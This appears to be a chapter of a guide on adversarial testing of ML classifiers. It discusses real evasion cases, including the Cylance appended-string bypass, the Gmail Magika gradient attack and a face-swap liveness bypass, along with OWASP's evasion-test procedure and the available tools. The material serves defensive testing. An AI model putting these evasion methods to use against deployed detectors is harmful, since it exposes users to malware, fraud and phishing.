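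Optimised attacks would work on such detectors if phishers tried them. When Ji and colleagues applied white-box perturbations to logos, detection got much worse, and the attacks transferred between models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors* (Roh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) also found that PhishIntention and another detector, DynaPhish, were far less robust under attack than the original studies had reported.

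The best-documented fraud against a face-verification service needed no optimisation. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a New Jersey man used stolen identities to file at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office (2023), reports that the state approved dozens of them and that losses came to at least $3.4 million. California relied on a private company, ID.me, to verify claimants. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes records of attacks on AI systems, reports that he obtained fake driving licences showing him in wigs and uploaded them with a selfie. ID.me's system matched the selfie to the photograph on the licence.

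FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* describes a fraud in which the selfie and the forged licence showed the same man. The article treated this as a failure of face recognition, but the match was correct. The system failed to detect the forgery, and perhaps also failed to notice the same face appearing under different names. A face matcher with perfect robust accuracy would still have accepted him. ID.me's investigators eventually noticed the fraud and reported it, but only after a great deal of money had been lost.

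### Demonstrations on commercial products

The ID.me record comes from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE. The catalogue also contains many demonstrations by researchers, which show that an attack is possible but not that criminals are using it.

PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* reports that researchers at the security firm Skylight got malicious files past Cylance's malware detector by adding a single string of text to the end of each file. Like a universal perturbation for images, the string worked without a new search for each file.

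In another exercise, MITRE's red team used a physical disguise to make a commercial face-identification service return a wrong answer that the team had chosen. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* lists ordinary hacking steps in the same operation, such as finding valid accounts. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes a third red team, which worked as white-box testing assumes. It had obtained the target model and its data, so it could optimise the inputs offline and then send them to the live service.

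A more recent case, from December 2025, concerns banks that verify new customers through a phone app. The app includes a liveness test, a classifier that decides whether a real person is in front of the camera. iProov (2025), a biometrics company, reports that its red team passed this test under a false identity by using face-swapping software and feeding the result into the app through a virtual camera. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) notes that the team did this in a test environment. iProov has a commercial interest in such findings, but the tools are widely available, which makes the attack more worrying than one that needs a machine-learning expert.

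### The attack on Gmail's malware pipeline

For gradient attacks, the most important recent case is an experiment on Gmail. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked the live system with Google's permission. Gmail can't afford to run its most advanced scanners on every attachment, so it checks files in stages:

1. A fast scan looks for known malware.
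2. Classifiers work out what type of file it is. One of them, a neural network called Magika, reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end.
3. Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as one for PDFs.

Magika chooses which scanner examines a file, so if it misclassifies a PDF as a Windows program, the wrong scanner examines the PDF and may find nothing. The attackers therefore needed to fool only Magika, not the specialised scanner. Google had published Magika's code and weights, and Gmail was using the same weights, so the attackers had full white-box access.

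Researchers attacked Magika with a method originally designed to attack language models. For each byte they could change, they computed a gradient to find promising replacements. They then tried a random selection of these replacements, kept the one that lowered the loss most, and repeated. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases.

The 90% figure is for Magika alone. Nasr and colleagues showed that files could get through the whole pipeline, but only as a proof of concept, and they assumed the malware was new enough to pass the first scan. They also developed a defence, which Google has since deployed. Against the defended model, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

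Magika was a high priority for testing because scanners depended on it. A team ranking its classifiers by what they decide would probably have put it near the bottom, since recognising file types sounds harmless. Magika's developers had never presented it as robust to attack, and had even invited people to send them adversarial examples. A model like this can become critical to security just because another team builds on it.

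### Are gradient tests misdirected?

Testing classifiers with PGD may seem pointless if real attackers blur logos and forge licences. Apruzzese and colleagues report that Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, sees no reason to give adversarial examples priority when so many more common attacks already evade detection. Berlin adds that optimising an example costs criminals less than building a tool that can produce many varied attacks with no telltale marks in common.

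*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients, and these systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. The features also constrain each other, which makes many perturbations impossible. The paper repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and achieve little in this field.

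This is a better argument against defences than against testing, because running a PGD attack on a model the company already owns costs far less than adversarial training and may show that the defence isn't needed.

But gradient tests also usually measure the wrong kind of change. Cropping a logo is a very large perturbation in any pixel norm, so a phishing detector could have perfect robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and still fail on all 100 pages in the phishing study. A white-box test covers the worst case only within its budget, and phishers have no reason to stay within it.

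The research behind these tests has a similar bias. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only 20% included experiments on a real system.

The lack of reported gradient attacks is weak evidence of what attackers will do next year, because they choose whatever is easiest. Disguising malware by hand is laborious, and in the Gmail case Nasr and colleagues found that a standard gradient attack on a public model was easier. AI agents can already carry out some adaptive attacks on image classifiers without help, so attackers' lack of expertise will protect defenders less and less.

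Gradient attacks are still worth testing, but tests should start with simple changes to the input for every classifier that someone has a reason to fool. Gradient attacks should follow if attackers can obtain the model or a close substitute, or if a single mistake would be very harmful. It seems reasonable to leave gradient attacks until last for a network-intrusion model that no outsider can download or query.

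### OWASP's test procedure

OWASP's procedure for evasion tests can accommodate both views, because the tester first decides which attackers to imitate. The test checks whether some inputs cause the model to make errors, whether the system can slow down or stop the search for those inputs, and whether an attacker could prepare them on a surrogate model. A tester who calls the model directly, without rate limits or monitoring, can't answer the second question.

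The tester first defines which altered inputs are feasible, meaning that an attacker could produce them and get them past the other controls. If a person looks at each image, the tester might limit the change using one of the usual norms or SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look. For sound, the limit could be in decibels. The criteria also have to account for how the system collects its data. For example, an attacker can't make precise changes to individual pixels if the images come straight from a low-resolution camera.

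The tester then searches for feasible inputs that would cause unacceptable harm:

1. **White-box search.** The tester uses the model's parameters and an attack such as PGD, and tries changes spread over the whole input as well as local ones such as stickers. The starting points should include inputs that belong to none of the classes. For a sign reader, that could be an advertising poster.
2. **Black-box search.** The tester repeats this using only the model's output, for example with Square Attack.
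3. **Transfer.** The tester runs the white-box search on a surrogate and tries the results on the target.
4. **Heuristic changes.** The tester uses knowledge of the task to guess what might work, such as synonyms, typing errors or a rotated image. OWASP suggests checking whether a red balloon on a pavement registers as a stop sign.

OWASP allows testers to skip the white-box search if attackers are unlikely to get the parameters. They can also stop as soon as one search finds a feasible input that would do unacceptable harm. Stopping early saves effort, but if the white-box search comes first and succeeds, testers won't learn whether a misspelling would also have fooled the system. It would be better to start with the heuristic changes, since they are closer to what phishers do and are the easiest to try.

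Developers can reasonably skip the white-box search for a low-priority classifier. For a high-priority one, relying on the parameters staying secret would be a mistake, since developers can run the search themselves and learn how bad a leak would be.

If the tester is unsure whether an input is feasible, they check separately, perhaps by printing a sticker and photographing it or by sending the input through the existing detection tools.

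### How long to keep searching

OWASP says to continue for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. This is difficult to estimate, and counting queries isn't enough. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that each got past seven detectors. The contestants couldn't see inside the detectors, which returned only a probability. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector:

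| Final rank | Queries | Time until the last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 days, two people |
| 3 | 608 | 12 days, one person |
| 4 | 9,982 | Not stated, mostly automated |

The runner-up needed 343 queries. The winners used the fewest queries but were the last to finish, and their method depended on detailed knowledge of web pages. The team that used nearly 10,000 queries probably put in much less human effort, because its search was automatic. The winners' 42 days overstate how much work they did, since they deliberately waited to see how others did. But a tester who limits an attack to a few hundred queries is still assuming either an expert with time to spare or an attacker who gives up early.

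The number of inputs tested matters as well as the time spent on each. If an attack fails on all of 100 randomly chosen inputs, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because an attack with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. In general, if all n attempts fail, the success rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. For a malware detector that faces 2,000 attempts a year, a 3% rate would mean 60 successes, so a high-priority classifier needs a much larger sample. This bound applies only to the attack tested, and a badly chosen attack can fail on any number of inputs even when a better one would succeed.

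### Pass or fail, and the age of a horse

The system fails if the tester finds a feasible input that would cause unacceptable harm on the target. The developers then have to add protection and repeat the test until the system passes.

OWASP illustrates this with the model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester decides against a white-box search because an attacker is very unlikely to steal the model. Using a black-box search, the tester finds some adversarial examples, but most aren't feasible. The feasible ones cause only harmless mistakes, so at this point the model seems safe.

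The tester then considers transfer attacks. No existing model does a similar task, but a database of horse pictures with ages is available. According to the risk analysis, a likely attacker is an experienced machine-learning expert with several days to spare, so the tester does what such a person would do and trains a surrogate on the database. The tester then uses PGD on the surrogate to produce several altered pictures. Some of them also mislead the real model, one in a way that would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test.

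The result depends heavily on the attacker the tester had in mind. If the risk analysis had described a horse dealer with no technical skills, the tester would have had no reason to train a surrogate and might have passed the same model. The dealer could still dye a horse's grey hairs or choose a flattering photograph, so a test for that attacker should include heuristic changes like these.

The way the model failed limits what the developers can do about it. A stricter rate limit would hardly help against a transfer attack, but adversarial training might. The developers could also require a vet's opinion before anyone relies on the estimate for an expensive horse, which would reduce the harm without changing the model. Whatever they choose, the second test needs a new search for harmful pictures. If they only check that the original picture no longer fools the model, they will learn almost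 nothing about whether others would.

Letting through one harmful input is a sensible threshold for failing a malware detector, since a single infected file can be enough for an attacker to get into a network. That threshold is too strict for a spam filter, which misses some spam even when nobody is attacking it. OWASP recognises that some uses become unacceptable only after a series of successful attacks, but doesn't say how to set the limit. A team could decide in advance, for instance, that the filter fails if an attacker with a free account and two days can raise the share of missed spam from 2% to over 10%.

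Read literally, the strict rule would also fail the most robust image classifiers when attackers control the pixels and mistakes are dangerous. These systems will usually need controls around the model, such as a second sensor or a human check, to pass.

### Tools for testing

OWASP reviews five open-source tools for testing predictive models:

| Tool | Types of data | Works with | GitHub stars in 2024 |
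|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Images, text, audio, video, tables | PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn, XGBoost and others | About 4,900 |
| TextAttack | Text | PyTorch, Hugging Face | About 3,700 |
| Foolbox | Images | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | About 2,800 |
| DeepSec | Images | PyTorch | 209 |
| Armory | Images, text, audio, video, tables | TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch | About 176 |

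ART is the obvious starting point for a company with several kinds of classifier. It is the only one of the five tools that is listed as supporting tree-based models such as XGBoost, which many firms use for tabular data. TextAttack suits spam filters and other text classifiers. For images, Foolbox is a simpler alternative to ART, and AutoAttack, which isn't among the five, is a good minimum test.

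The star counts are two years old, and they measure popularity, not maintenance. OWASP's remarks about regular updates may be equally out of date. Before adopting a tool, a team should check the date of its latest release, whether anyone answers recent bug reports, and whether it runs with the team's current version of PyTorch or TensorFlow. These checks matter most for DeepSec and Armory, which had the fewest users to notice a problem.

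A well-maintained tool can still contain a weak attack. ART's version of APGD, for example, scored low in AttackBench. It is therefore worth trying each attack on a model with a known answer, such as the three-input classifier from the beginning. At (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), no L∞ attack should change its prediction with a budget of 0.11, and any competent white-box attack should succeed with 0.12.
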